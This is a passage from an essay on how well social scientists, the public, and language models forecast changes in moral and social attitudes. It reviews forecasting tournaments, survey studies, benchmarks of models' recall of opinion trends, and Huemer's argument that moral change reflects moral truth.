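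The fall in acceptance of same-sex relations is harder for the theory to explain. Acceptance has one of the largest argument advantages of any moral opinion, and in the model an advantaged opinion never loses ground. Between 2021 and 2024 acceptance fell from 43% to 36% among Republicans and also from 76% to 71% among Democrats, although in the theory liberals lead everyone else towards the advantaged opinion. The theory's defenders can reply that political events disrupt the trend for a while and that arguments win in the long run. That reply is reasonable once or twice, but if they use it for every failed prediction, no survey result could count against the theory. Gallup's analyst, who found that liberal trends on many other issues had also stalled or reversed, thinks it is too early to say whether the change will last. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson have published forecasts for 102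 opinions up to 2030, so the next few waves of the GSS will show whether the earlier trend resumes.

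## How well people forecast social and attitude change

In 2020, a group led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann used two tournaments to test how well social scientists forecast attitudes. On most questions, the scientists did no better than simple statistical rules or a sample of the public (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023, *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*).

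### The two tournaments

Teams of social, behavioural and data scientists forecast up to 12 monthly series about the United States:

- Well-being: life satisfaction, positive emotion and negative emotion, which the organisers estimated from the wording of Twitter posts.
- Politics: support for the Democrats, support for the Republicans, and the gap between the two parties' supporters in their approval of the president.
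- Bias: attitudes towards Asian Americans, attitudes towards African Americans, and the habit of associating men with careers and women with family.

Each kind of bias had two series. The "explicit" series recorded how people rated the groups when asked. The "implicit" series recorded how quickly people sorted words or pictures in a computer task, on the theory that they are faster when a pairing fits their associations. Volunteers on a website supplied the data for both, and the organisers weighted it to match the American population.

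Each team received data going back to January 2017 and chose which series to forecast. The first tournament began in May 2020, early in the pandemic. Six months later the organisers gave out newer data, let the original teams revise their forecasts and admitted new teams. They also paid 802 members of the public to forecast some of the series in the first tournament, using the same data as the scientists.

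### The error measure

A miss of two points means one thing for a party's poll rating and another for life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. To compare them, the Collaborative used the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). It divides the average size of a forecast's misses by the average size of the past changes from one month to the next:

MASE = average of |actual − forecast| / average of |reading − previous month's reading|

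Suppose a party's support over four months was 40%, 42%, 41% and 44%. It moved by 2, 1 and 3 points, an average of 2 points a month. A forecaster then predicted 44%, 45% and 46% for the next three months, but the party got 47%, 49% and 51%. The forecasts missed by 3, 4 and 5 points, an average of 4. Dividing the average miss by the average monthly change gives a MASE of 4/2 = 2.

A score of 1 means that the forecast missed by as much as predicting each past month by repeating the month before. That is a tough standard for a one-year forecast, because those predictions were for only one month ahead. If a series wandered at random, the typical miss would grow with the square root of the number of months ahead, and even the best possible forecast would score about 2.4 on average over a year. The standard is also tougher because the past readings came from before the pandemic, when most of the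 series were calmer.

The scientists' average score ranged from about 1.0 on the easiest series to 5.9 on the hardest in the first tournament, and from about 0.8 to 4.2 in the second. These scores are hard to interpret alone, so the Collaborative also ran three simple rules over the same months. One rule predicted values typical of the whole past series. Another started from the latest reading and added random changes like those in the past. The third extended a straight line through a stretch of past data.

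### Scientists, simple rules and the public

| | First tournament | Second tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Months to forecast | May 2020 to April 2021 | November 2020 to April 2021 |
| Months of past data | 39 | 45 |
| Teams | 86 | 120 |
| Forecasts | 359 | 546 |
| Series on which scientists beat all three rules | 1 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Series on which scientists beat the average of the three rules | 3 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

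Beating all three rules is a hard test, since nobody could know in advance which rule would do best. The scientists do better against the average of the three. But even when the Collaborative kept only the five best teams for each series, a straight line had a smaller error about half the time. On political polarization in the second tournament, the straight line's error was about half that of the scientists.

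Scientists beat every simple rule only on series about bias. These were explicit gender bias in the first tournament, and implicit gender bias and all four racial series in the second. Gender stereotypes were among the easier series to forecast in both tournaments. Bias against African Americans was among the hardest in the first, when teams overestimated it. The Collaborative suggests, while calling it speculation, that the protests after the murder of George Floyd changed racial attitudes just after most teams had made their forecasts. By the second tournament, teams had several months of post-protest data, and the simple rules' errors on explicit bias against African Americans were 2.2 to 2.9 times as large as the teams' errors.

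The scientists were more accurate than the public on four of the 12 series: life satisfaction, polarization and the two kinds of gender bias. The evidence of a difference was strong only for life satisfaction. The public took part only in the first tournament, so nobody knows whether they would also have forecast racial bias well once they had seen the newer data.

### What accurate teams had in common

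About four in ten forecasts relied on theory or intuition alone. These were less accurate than forecasts that used past data, and in the first tournament they were not reliably better than the public's. Simple statistical models did better than complicated ones. Teams also did better if they drew on several disciplines, had published research on the topic, or had entered forecasting tournaments before.

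Confidence was unrelated to accuracy, and taking the course of the pandemic into account helped little. Apart from differences between the series, everything the Collaborative recorded about the teams and their methods together explained only about 4% of the variation in error.

Many teams made forecasts close to the last few readings they had seen. The pandemic then pushed several series away from those levels before they gradually returned, so forecasts for the first six months were worse than forecasts for the following six, with average scores of 3.16 and 2.59 (lower is better). Newer data improved the forecasts, but original teams that revised their forecasts after seeing their mistakes did no better than teams that had just joined.

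### From one year to several decades

None of the 12 series records whether people think something is right or wrong, so none measures moral opinion directly. The ratings of racial groups come closest, but someone can feel little warmth towards a group and still think it wrong to discriminate against its members. The tournaments also covered a single, unusual year. The Collaborative chose series that theories linked to disease or isolation, in order to stress-test those theories, and accepts that scientists might forecast better in normal times.

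The short horizon matters because slow trends are easier to miss over a year than over a generation. Suppose acceptance of some practice rises by an average of one point a year, while chance events typically push it two points up or down each year. After one year, chance has typically moved acceptance more than the trend has. After 25 years, the trend has added 25 points, while chance has typically moved it by only about 10, because independent pushes partly cancel out. Someone who is bad at one-year forecasts could therefore be good at 25-year ones if the trend lasts.

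### Quick predictions by psychologists

Early in the pandemic, psychologists also made predictions in the press, but few had a statistical model to rely on. Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments*, collected 719 of their public statements about the pandemic's effects and then tested the accuracy of such judgements. In April and May 2020 they asked 717 scientists, most of them psychologists, how various aspects of American life would change. They asked 394 members of the American public the same questions.

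After six months, reliable figures existed for ten of these. The scientists had predicted the right direction 50.5% of the time, which is about chance, and the public did about as well. After a year, Hutcherson and colleagues could check only five predictions, and the scientists had got 35.1% of the directions right. People who considered themselves experts on a question were no more accurate on it.

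Nearly all the scientists made some of the same mistakes, which these averages don't show. At six months, 89% were right about depression, which had risen, but only 13% were right about life satisfaction. At 12 months, only 9% were right about depression. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, 700 people answering five questions provide little more evidence than one typical scientist answering them. The 35% therefore doesn't show that psychologists are reliably worse than a coin flip. On concern about climate change, perhaps the closest of the ten to a moral opinion, 42% were right.

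Scientists also had difficulty judging change that had already happened. In autumn 2020, Hutcherson and colleagues asked another 270 scientists how the same things had changed over the previous six months, and their answers were right 51.9% of the time. Few of them can have seen any figures, because nobody had yet published any for most of the questions.

### Misjudging past change

Anyone who extrapolates a trend from memory needs to remember the past correctly. Mastroianni and Dana (2022), in *Widespread misperceptions of long-term attitude change*, asked Americans to estimate what share of the public held various attitudes in years that were decades apart, such as how many people agreed in 1986 and in 2018 that children sometimes need a hard spanking. For 49 of 51 attitudes, their estimates of the change differed from the polls by more than chance would explain. Mastroianni suggests in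 *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*, published on Experimental History, that such mistakes could be self-fulfilling, because someone who wrongly thinks fascism is becoming more popular may be more inclined to try it.

Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025), in *The accuracy of gist*, object that this test requires people to be as precise as pollsters. They reanalysed the same answers along with two earlier sets of their own, from 2,236 people in all. In each set, the average perceived change correlated with the actual change at just over 0.7. People who thought an opinion had gained or lost support were right about the direction 70% of the time.

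The two results are compatible, since people can know which side gained support without knowing how much. Some of the accuracy may also come from assuming that Americans have become more liberal about everything. That assumption gets many directions right, which is enough to produce a good part of the correlation. Vartanova and colleagues reply that people also notice which opinions moved fastest, although they underestimate the very fastest changes, such as the growth in support for gay marriage.

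On a few issues, including gun laws and climate change, people's impressions differed more from the polls. Vartanova and colleagues suggest that when people lack direct signs of what others think, they infer the change that ought to have happened. For example, they may assume that so many mass shootings must have increased support for stricter gun laws. If this hypothesis is right, people's own views about what is reasonable affect what they believe about the past.

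### Expecting others to come round

There is better evidence that people's views affect what they believe about the future. Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017), in *The Belief in a Favorable Future*, asked 254 Americans for their own views on nine topics and how they expected other people's views to change. Of those who wanted abortion to be easier to obtain, 91% predicted that more Americans would want this in 20 years, compared with 47% of those who wanted it to be harder to obtain. The same bias appeared on all nine topics, including whether people would prefer Coke or Pepsi.

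In a second experiment, 602 people estimated what share of participants supported Donald Trump and what that share would be in a year. His supporters estimated 49% and predicted a rise to 57%, while his detractors estimated 37% and predicted a fall to 29%. The gap between the two groups was 12 points for the present and 28 points for the future. Offering people money for an accurate forecast did not remove the bias.

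The bias is strongest when people regard their view as objective rather than a matter of taste. Rogers and colleagues attribute it to people's confidence that they see the world as it is. People who think their opponents are merely uninformed can expect them to discover the truth in time. This would be reasonable for someone who was right, in a society that tended to discover such truths, but people on both sides of a dispute expect it, and they can't both be right. In Harvard Kennedy School's *Paralysis through optimism*, Rogers adds that people who expect their side to win may do less to help it win.

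This bias ties people's forecasts to their moral views, which makes correct forecasts easy to misread. Suppose 1,000 people are evenly split over a practice, and 80% of each side expect their own view to gain ground. If the supporters' view gains ground, 400 supporters and only 100 opponents will have predicted it. A historian who agrees with the supporters could then conclude that people with the right moral view were four times as likely to foresee the change. The opponents would have looked just as far-sighted if their view had gained ground instead.

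People also seem to misjudge which of their opponents will change their minds. *Respondents with more extreme views show moderation of opinions in multi-year surveys* (Klein and Stavrova, 2023) used surveys that followed 16,238 people in the United States and the Netherlands, some for as long as 13 years. People with extreme views were more likely to change them than moderates were, and they tended to become more moderate. Participants in an experiment expected extremists to be more stubborn than moderates. The survey finding may be partly an artifact of measurement, since someone at the end of a scale can only move one way. Still, the finding is a reason to be wary of forecasts like Adam Smith's, which depended on slaveholders never changing their minds.

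### Hidden preferences and sudden change

Some changes are hard to foresee because people conceal what they think. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for expressing a public view that differs from one's private view because of social pressure. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he used the idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including the people who took part. He cites a survey of East Germans from a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, in which only 5% said that a year earlier they had expected such a revolution.

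Kuran assumes that people dislike pretending but fear the consequences of speaking out, and that speaking out becomes safer as more people do it. Each person therefore has a threshold, the number of others who must speak out before that person will.

Imagine ten villagers who all privately object to a local custom. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must object openly before that villager will. The thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The villager with a threshold of 0 objects openly, but nobody joins in. Then one of the villagers with a threshold of 2 quarrels with the priest, and her threshold drops to 1. She speaks out, the two objectors are enough to bring in the other villager with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten have objected. If the quarrel had instead lowered the last villager's threshold from 9 to 8, nobody else would have spoken out.

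To predict this, a forecaster would need to know everyone's threshold, and people may not know their own. Surveys can provide part of this information. Researchers sometimes give one group four statements and another group the same four plus a sensitive one, and ask people only how many they agree with. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% of people agree with the sensitive statement, and nobody has had to admit it. This method estimates what people privately think, but not how many others would have to speak out before they would.

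Kuran also explains why sudden changes look predictable afterwards. Once a regime has fallen, its real opponents can speak freely, and many of its former supporters claim they were opponents too. Historians then find plenty of evidence of discontent that nobody could see beforehand. His own account has a similar weakness, because researchers rarely measure thresholds in advance, and they can attribute almost any sudden change to hidden preferences once it has happened.

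People can misjudge majority opinion even when everyone answers pollsters honestly. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) found that 66% to 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, while the average American thought only a minority did. Supporters had told pollsters their views, so a forecaster could correct this mistake by reading the polls.

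Preference falsification is a particular problem for forecasts of moral opinion because surveys record what people are willing to say. If the villagers had filled in a questionnaire that the priest could read, it would have shown opposition to the custom rising from 10% to 100% within days, even though none of them had changed their mind. Someone could have predicted that shift by understanding who was pretending, without taking a view on whether the custom is wrong.

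### Does expert failure make a correct moral forecast impressive?

In 1990, 13% of Americans saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations, and by 2021, 62% did. Social scientists struggle to forecast attitudes even a year ahead, so if someone had predicted this majority in 1990, it might seem that they had recognized what the scientists couldn't, that there had never been anything wrong with such relations.

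That conclusion doesn't follow, even though the example favours it. The simplest rule would have failed, since a straight line through the survey readings for 1973 and 1990 puts acceptance at about 17% in 2021. Counting the kinds of argument available to each side might have done better.

Forecasters can do well by luck. If 1,000 people toss a coin for each of five opinions to predict whether it will become more or less popular, about 31 of them will get all five right. Luck mattered in the tournaments too. Only one of the top teams in the first tournament was also among the winners of the second, though teams that did well in the first tended to do somewhat better in the second.

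Another problem is that people remember successful predictions better than failed ones. Suppose 100 reformers each predict that their cause will triumph, and ten are right. If later generations remember half of the successful predictions and one in a hundred of the failed ones, they will remember about five successes and one failure, and the reformers will seem to have been right more than 80% of the time. Few people now recall, for example, that in 1904 the scientist Francis Galton told a London audience that eugenics had strong claims to become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future".

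The failure of experts does not show that a task is hard, either. In the tournaments, straight-line forecasts were often more accurate than the experts' forecasts, and forecasts that used only theory or intuition were the least accurate. Someone who does better than the experts may just have paid more attention to the data. The experts also had a harder task than the person in 1990, because they had to give a figure for every month, whereas the prediction about same-sex relations comes true if acceptance passes 50% at any time. The Forecasting Collaborative notes that a prediction of a single event is more likely to be right than a prediction of a whole series.

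If the person in 1990 had a long record of such predictions, failures included, and had beaten every simple rule, luck and selective memory would be poor explanations for the success. Something other than moral insight could still explain it. The person might have known how many gay people were keeping their relationships secret, and guessed that families would become more accepting once they learned that a son or sister was gay. A preacher who thought same-sex relations sinful could have learned the same things from his congregation and made the same prediction.

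## How well language models forecast moral opinion

Language models are trained on far more text about public opinion than any scientist in the forecasting tournaments has read. That should help them forecast it, but it also makes their forecasts hard to assess. If a survey was published before a model's training cut-off, a model that correctly "forecasts" the result may be repeating it from its training data.

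Testing a model on surveys from after its training cut-off solves only part of this problem. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026), which compares pretrained forecasting models with older statistical methods, points out that the new readings can't have been in a model's training data, but many series of the same kind may have been. People write a great deal about the GSS, so a model that forecasts its results well might do worse on an obscure survey.

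### Forecasting American opinion from 2010 to 2024

The most direct test comes from a self-published, exploratory preprint from February 2026. Its author gave an OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, GSS figures up to 2010 for 16 questions and asked it to predict the 2024 figures. Each figure was the share of respondents who gave the answer the author classed as liberal or progressive.

The forecasts missed by 6.4 percentage points on average, compared with 9.2 for predicting no change. Most of the questions were about matters such as government spending, gun permits and trust in other people. These four are closer to moral opinion, although only the one on premarital sex asks whether something is wrong:

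| Answer | 2010 | Forecast for 2024 | Reported for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premarital sex is not wrong at all | 53% | 56% | 65% |
| Abortion should be legal for any reason | 44% | 46% | 60% |
| Marijuana should be legal | 48% | 60% | 68% |
| Opposes the death penalty | 32% | 30% | 40% |

On these four questions, the model's forecasts were off by about 10 points on average, compared with 14 for a forecast of no change. All four of the model's forecasts were too low. Across the 16 questions, the liberal share rose by an average of 7.8 points, while the model had predicted a rise of 3.3.

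According to the preprint's text, the model got 15 of 16 directions right, but the table of results marks two misses, which leaves 14. The misses were on the death penalty and on the share of people who call themselves liberal, which the model predicted would rise slightly but which stayed at 29%. Someone who predicted that every liberal share would rise would have got 13 right.

The model's accuracy looks less impressive next to a rule almost as crude as "no change", which is to add a fixed number of points to every 2010 reading. Adding five points gives an average error of 6.9 points, and adding eight gives 6.1, which is better than the model. Nobody in 2010 could have known to add eight, but vaguely expecting Americans to become somewhat more liberal about everything would have produced most of the model's advantage over "no change".

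The model also had an advantage because its training text ran to September 2021 and could have covered about 11 of the 14 years it was supposed to forecast. But it doesn't seem to have retrieved the later figures. The preprint gives 2018 readings for five of the questions, and repeating those would have missed the 2024 figures by 4.6 points on average, while the model missed them by 9.8. The model may have learned in general which opinions were becoming more common, which would help it predict the direction of changes more than their size.

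According to the preprint, the choice of questions may also overstate the model's accuracy, because all of them had shown some change in the past. Same-sex relations, the GSS series with the best-known rise and fall, is on the preprint's list of variables but not in this table of results.

### The fall that GPT-4o missed

The same preprint has a cleaner test on same-sex relations, because GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, has a training cut-off of October 2023 and the GSS began its 2024 interviews the following April. The prompt assigned the model the role of a social scientist in 2021, gave it the six readings from 1973 to 2021, and asked what share of Americans would see nothing wrong with same-sex relations in 2024. The reported figure was about 55%.

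| Method | Forecast for 2024 | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the six readings | 61% | 6 points |
| No change since 2021 | 62% | 7 points |
| Constant drift in log odds | 66% | 11 points |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 14 points |

The model forecast a faster rise in acceptance than any in the data. Acceptance had risen fastest between 2010 and 2018, by almost 1.9 percentage points a year, and three more years at that pace would have brought it to just under 68%.

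GPT-4o was also much too confident. Its 90% interval ran from 66% to 72%, so it gave very little probability to the figure staying at 62%. On 17 questions for 2024, its 80% intervals contained the reported figure only 59% of the time. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* found the same overconfidence in pretrained forecasting models on subjects including weather and exchange rates, while the older statistical methods tended to be too cautious.

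GPT-4o's training data may have included evidence that acceptance had stopped rising. The GSS released its 2022 figure, 61%, five months before the training cut-off, and Gallup's own series had dropped to 64% by May 2023. But the prompt told the model to answer as if it were 2021, and a model that followed this instruction would have used neither figure. The test therefore can't show what GPT-4o would have predicted if the prompt had allowed it to use all its training data.

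One large error is weak evidence about a forecaster's general skill. GPT-4o predicted 73% support for legal marijuana, and the reported figure was 68.5%. The preprint, which proposes aligning AI with forecasts of people's values, describes the fall in acceptance of same-sex relations as probably short-term noise. Later GPT-4o forecasts, made with the 2024 result available, put acceptance at 66% in 2030 and 80% in 2100. The interval for support for legal marijuana in 2050 extends to 103%, so a language model's forecasts can exceed 100%, as straight-line projections can.

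### Recalling how opinion changed

A model could forecast badly because the future is hard to predict, or because it poorly understands how opinion changes. Asking it about changes that have already happened is one way to find out which. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a survey question, a country and a year, and asked what percentage of people had chosen each answer, then asked again with only the year changed. Its 10,360 pairs cover 408 questions in 72 countries between 1985 and 2022.

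Unlike the prompts for the GSS forecasts, these prompts contained no earlier survey results. The models had to rely on what they had learned in training, which could include reports of the same surveys used in the test. The task therefore tested memory and general knowledge, much like asking Americans what the public thought about spanking in 1986.

To measure change, Saha and colleagues compare the whole spread of answers. For a question with *k* ordered answers, let *F* be the share of people who chose a given answer or an earlier one. The distance between two years is

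*W* = Σ |*F*(new) − *F*(old)| / (*k* − 1)

One question asks whether army rule is a good way to govern Bangladesh. In 1996, 1.0% said "very good", 6.8% said "very good" or "fairly good", and 29.9% gave any answer except "very bad". In 2018 these shares were 13.1%, 39.0% and 61.2%. The three increases total 75.6 points and average 25.2, which is a distance of 0.25. The average answer therefore moved a quarter of the way along the scale towards approval. The most common answer was "very bad" in both years, so a test that scored only the most common answer would have recorded no change.

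The models could often predict a country's moral opinion in one survey year but had trouble predicting how it differed in another. When opinion had changed at least moderately between two surveys, a model's predictions for both years were closer to the same survey in 80–87% of pairs. Each prediction was closer to the survey from its own year in only 9–15% of pairs. Depending on the model, the predictions for the two years were identical in 10–56% of the pairs where opinion had changed. This was after Saha and colleagues had removed the quarter of cases that each model seemed to know least about.

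When the models predicted a change, they predicted its direction better than its size. The larger the actual change, the more often they got its direction right, but the smaller the fraction of it they predicted. For large changes, they got the direction right 82–94% of the time on family and life priorities, but only about half the time, no better than chance, on democracy and social inequality.

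A forecaster who expects opinion to change may still underestimate large changes if they can't tell where those changes will occur. Suppose opinion will rise by 20 points on half of a set of questions and stay the same on the rest, and the forecaster can't tell which are which. Predicting a ten-point rise on every question minimizes the average squared error, but it underestimates every large change and predicts change where there is none. The models made both errors, and predicted noticeable change in about a third of the pairs where opinion had been stable. But such caution can't explain the many identical predictions, since a cautious forecaster who expected some movement would still predict a small change.

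Newer models have the same weakness. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and GPT-5.5 on 40 countries, using surveys from about 1999 to 2023. They combined ten survey measures to place countries on two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with economic and physical security to concern with tolerance and self-expression.

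For the ten countries that had moved in a clear direction, the typical model predicted only about half of the distance moved, with results ranging from 45% for Claude to 68% for Qwen. The models usually got the general direction right, but most countries had moved the same way, towards secular values and self-expression, so a model could score well by predicting that shift for every country.

Daryani and colleagues shuffled the time periods to test whether the models' answers reflected a particular country's history or only the worldwide trend. For example, they might compare the change a model described for a country from 2005 to 2012 with the actual change there from 2012 to 2017. If the model's answers reflected when the country had changed, shuffling should make the match worse. Shuffling made no difference for Qwen. Only Gemini did better with the periods in the right order in every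 version of the test.

The models did worst on reversals. Six countries, including Japan, India and Zimbabwe, had moved one way on the map and then turned back sharply. With four models, that gave 24 chances to reproduce a reversal. The model turned sharply at the right time in seven cases, and it also covered at least half the distance in only four of those. The models did this poorly on past reversals they could have read about, so it is hardly surprising that GPT-4o failed to anticipate one that was not yet in its data.

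### Which year's opinions do models reflect?

A model has to start from an estimate of current opinion, which may be out of date. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) compared GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's answers to 75 survey questions with three successive waves of the World Values Survey. Both models agreed most with the latest wave. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because people alive today supply the ratings that developers use to train models, and because the internet holds more text from recent years. The comparison covered only countries whose opinions the models already matched fairly well.

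The two studies of change over time qualify this result. Saha and colleagues asked about particular countries without naming a year, and found that the newest survey was the closest match in only 46–48% of cases. Daryani and colleagues found that the newest wave fitted best on average for every model, but it was the best match for only 36% of countries with Claude and 42% with GPT, and for about 57% with Gemini and Qwen. The average lag ranged from 4.5 years for Gemini to 7 years for Claude. The findings are compatible, because the newest wave can be the best single match overall even if the best match is more often one of the older waves.

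Telling the model which year to predict doesn't solve the problem. In the *ChronoCulture* tests, naming the year improved 20–44% of the predictions and made about as many worse. On average, it did help for the older year when opinion had changed a lot. So a modern model told to forecast from a past date may start from opinions that people adopted only later, which would make its forecast look better than it is.

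### Filling gaps in old surveys

Models do much better when they have people's actual answers. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, trained the language model Alpaca-7b on GSS answers from 68,846 Americans between 1972 and 2021. They reduced each question to a yes-or-no form and hid either individual people's answers, all the answers to a question in a particular year, or all the answers to a question in every year.

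They scored the predictions for individuals by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher chance of yes to a randomly chosen person who said yes than to a randomly chosen person who said no. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They also averaged the predictions to estimate the share of the public that said yes.

| Hidden answers | AUC | Public shares predicted within 5 points |
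|---|---|---|
| Some people's answers | 0.87 | 77% |
| A whole year's answers | 0.86 | 73% |
| All answers to a question | 0.73 | 19% |

The first two results are impressive, but neither task is forecasting. To fill in a missing year, the model could use answers to the same question from other years, often both before and after the gap, and the same people's answers to other questions in the missing year. Someone forecasting opinion in 2040 has no answers from that year or later. Estimating a missing 1996 result from the 1994 and 1998 results is far easier than extending the series by decades.

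Language ability explains only part of the success. A standard statistical method that ignores the wording of the questions and uses only patterns in the answers scored 0.85 on missing individual answers, almost as high as the language model. The language model's lead was larger for missing years, where the statistical method scored 0.80.

The model did best on opinions tied to people's other political views. Its AUC for missing years was about 0.95 on two abortion questions that divide liberals from conservatives, but 0.57 on dissatisfaction with work. It could predict someone's view of abortion from their other political views without using any arguments about abortion.

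Kim and Lee also used the model to estimate trends that nobody had measured. Only the 1994 and 1996 GSS included a question about how often people refuse meat for moral or environmental reasons. Using the model, Kim and Lee estimated that by 2018 about a quarter of Americans did so always or often. Because there are no later GSS data to check this estimate against, it is closer to a real forecast than the others, and there is much less reason to trust it.

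The poor result on unasked questions came from a small model that is now old. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 84 political questions from a large American survey of 2022. It compared having the model pose as one respondent at a time with asking it directly what percentage of a group would give each answer. Asking directly was more accurate in 77% of cases, mainly because the simulated respondents were too alike. Saha, Daryani, Liu and their respective colleagues all ask for percentages directly. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the survey was published before the model's training cut-off, so the training data may include some of the results.

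### Extrapolating values across centuries

*ProgressGym* takes on the more ambitious task of predicting how values change from one century to the next. Because there are no opinion surveys from the 13th century, it uses a language model for each century as a stand-in for the people of that period.

The developers asked each model 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas and general outlook, then reduced its answers to 19 numbers. Some of these measure how likely the model is to follow one moral rule when it conflicts with others. The developers count two models as having similar values if their lists of numbers, treated as vectors, point in nearly the same direction, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them.

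In the prediction task, a new model goes through the nine centuries in order. At each step, it sees many pairs of responses and learns which response in each pair that century's model prefers. Its score depends on how similar its values are to those of the century models, with more weight on later centuries. The new model therefore scores higher for resembling later values, whether or not they were an improvement.

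The simplest strategy is to train on each century's preferences as they arrive. The alternative is to extrapolate. The developers record a preference as +1 if a century model favours response A and −1 if it favours response B, and then continue the series. If they assume that the latest step will repeat, the rule is

next = 2 × latest − previous

Suppose one century favours B (−1) and the following century favours A (+1). Extrapolation gives +3 for the third century and +5 for the fourth, so the new model learns a stronger preference for A than any century has shown. If both centuries favour A, the value stays at +1. This is trend extrapolation again, applied to thousands of small preferences instead of one survey share.

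The developers tried two standard ways of training a model on preferences. RLHF first trains a separate model to score responses, and DPO learns from the preferences directly. They also varied whether each step continued from the previous step's model or started afresh. These are the scores on the prediction task (higher is better), where the extrapolating versions look two centuries ahead:

| Strategy | RLHF | DPO |
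|---|---|---|
| Follow each century, continuing | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Follow each century, starting afresh | 16.8 | 31.3 |
| Extrapolate, continuing | 18.1 | 30.1 |
| Extrapolate, starting afresh | 29.5 | 29.8 |

The method that followed each century's moral opinions without extrapolating scored best. It in effect predicted no change, a forecast that often does better than more elaborate ones. Extrapolation improved scores only with RLHF, and even its best RLHF score was below all four DPO scores.

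These results are too fragile to show whether values can be extrapolated over centuries. Another extrapolating version scored 5.1 or 27.2 with RLHF, depending only on whether it continued or started afresh. The developers call their results exploratory and say the century models have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. Nearly all the texts are in English. A model might also predict the 19-number profile of the next century's model perfectly and still be wrong about what people at the time believed, since books and legal documents record the views of the few who wrote them.

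Models trained only on old texts would have no later knowledge to leak into a forecast. *A Language Model from 1913* lists retrospective forecasting with such models as a direction for future research, including showing them "future" events to see how they react. The experiment by Yakura and colleagues doesn't test this kind of forecasting, since its participants were guessing talkie's moral verdicts. The verdicts also aren't a poll of opinion in 1930, because the researchers sampled many completions and kept ones that were coherent, short and possible to guess.

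### Why success with events may not carry over

AI systems have recently become very good at forecasting events. When the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched a benchmark for AI forecasters in February 2026, humans were still ahead. The platform projected that AI could overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament, for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* also reports a July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggesting that AI had matched superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records.

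Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that "parity" here means the analysis found no statistically significant difference between the two. The article, written by a forecaster who has worked with one of the AI companies, describes the tournament results as more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests. The strongest systems are usually specialized ones that combine language models with search tools and extra data. General-purpose models are about six months behind them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

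None of the opinion tests above used a system like this. GPT-4o was given six numbers and told to pretend it was 2021, while a modern AI forecaster can look up recent polls, read about the survey's methods and run statistical models. Such a forecaster could predict opinion on same-sex relations much better. There are still several reasons to doubt that skill at forecasting events will extend to moral opinion decades ahead.

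Much of the advantage of AI forecasters comes from reading quickly. Telling the Future describes a system that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. Such sources help when the answer is a few weeks away and evidence of it is already public. Today's documents contain no comparable evidence of what people will think about eating meat in 2060.

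Long-term forecasts of moral opinion are also harder to check than forecasts of events. Event questions resolve within months, so developers can check thousands of forecasts. They can also rerun a past question with only the information available at the time and see whether different instructions improve the forecast. The GSS has existed long enough to test 20-year forecasts on only two full periods that don't overlap. Its many questions don't make up for this, because opinions on related subjects tend to move together. Rerunning a forecast from the 1970s would also require a model that had never read about the 1980s.

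Long-range forecasts of opinion are also often conditional, such as a forecast of how acceptance of some practice would change if incomes doubled. Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts there thought the systems were still behind the best humans and expected them to improve gradually.

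These doubts are weaker for short forecasts. "Will more than 60% of Americans in the next GSS see nothing wrong with same-sex relations?" is an ordinary event question with a date and a definite answer. An AI forecaster could at least extrapolate the past trend in a straight line, then look for reasons to depart from it. Researchers could compare its answers with the forecasts up to 2030 that Strimling and colleagues have published.

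## Whether moral truth helps to explain moral change

A forecaster in 1850 who wanted to predict what doctors would believe about cholera in 1900 would have done better to find out what causes cholera than to study fashions in medicine, because the doctors were likely to find out too. If morality resembles medicine in this way, the best way to forecast moral opinion may be to work out which moral views are true, which would require some moral insight.

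That is so only if the truth of a moral view helps explain why people come to hold it. The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks it does, and he treats the history of moral opinion as evidence for moral realism.

### Huemer's argument

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Over the past few centuries, attitudes on many moral issues have moved in the same direction in nearly every society.
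2. Explanations that leave out moral truth can account for this only by assuming a large coincidence.
3. The pattern is what we should expect if liberal values are correct and people have some limited ability to recognize moral truths.
4. So until someone finds a better explanation, the pattern is evidence that people are slowly learning moral truths.

He uses "liberal" for the broad view that people are moral equals, that each person's dignity deserves respect, and that gratuitous violence and coercion are wrong. Most present-day conservatives are liberals in this sense.

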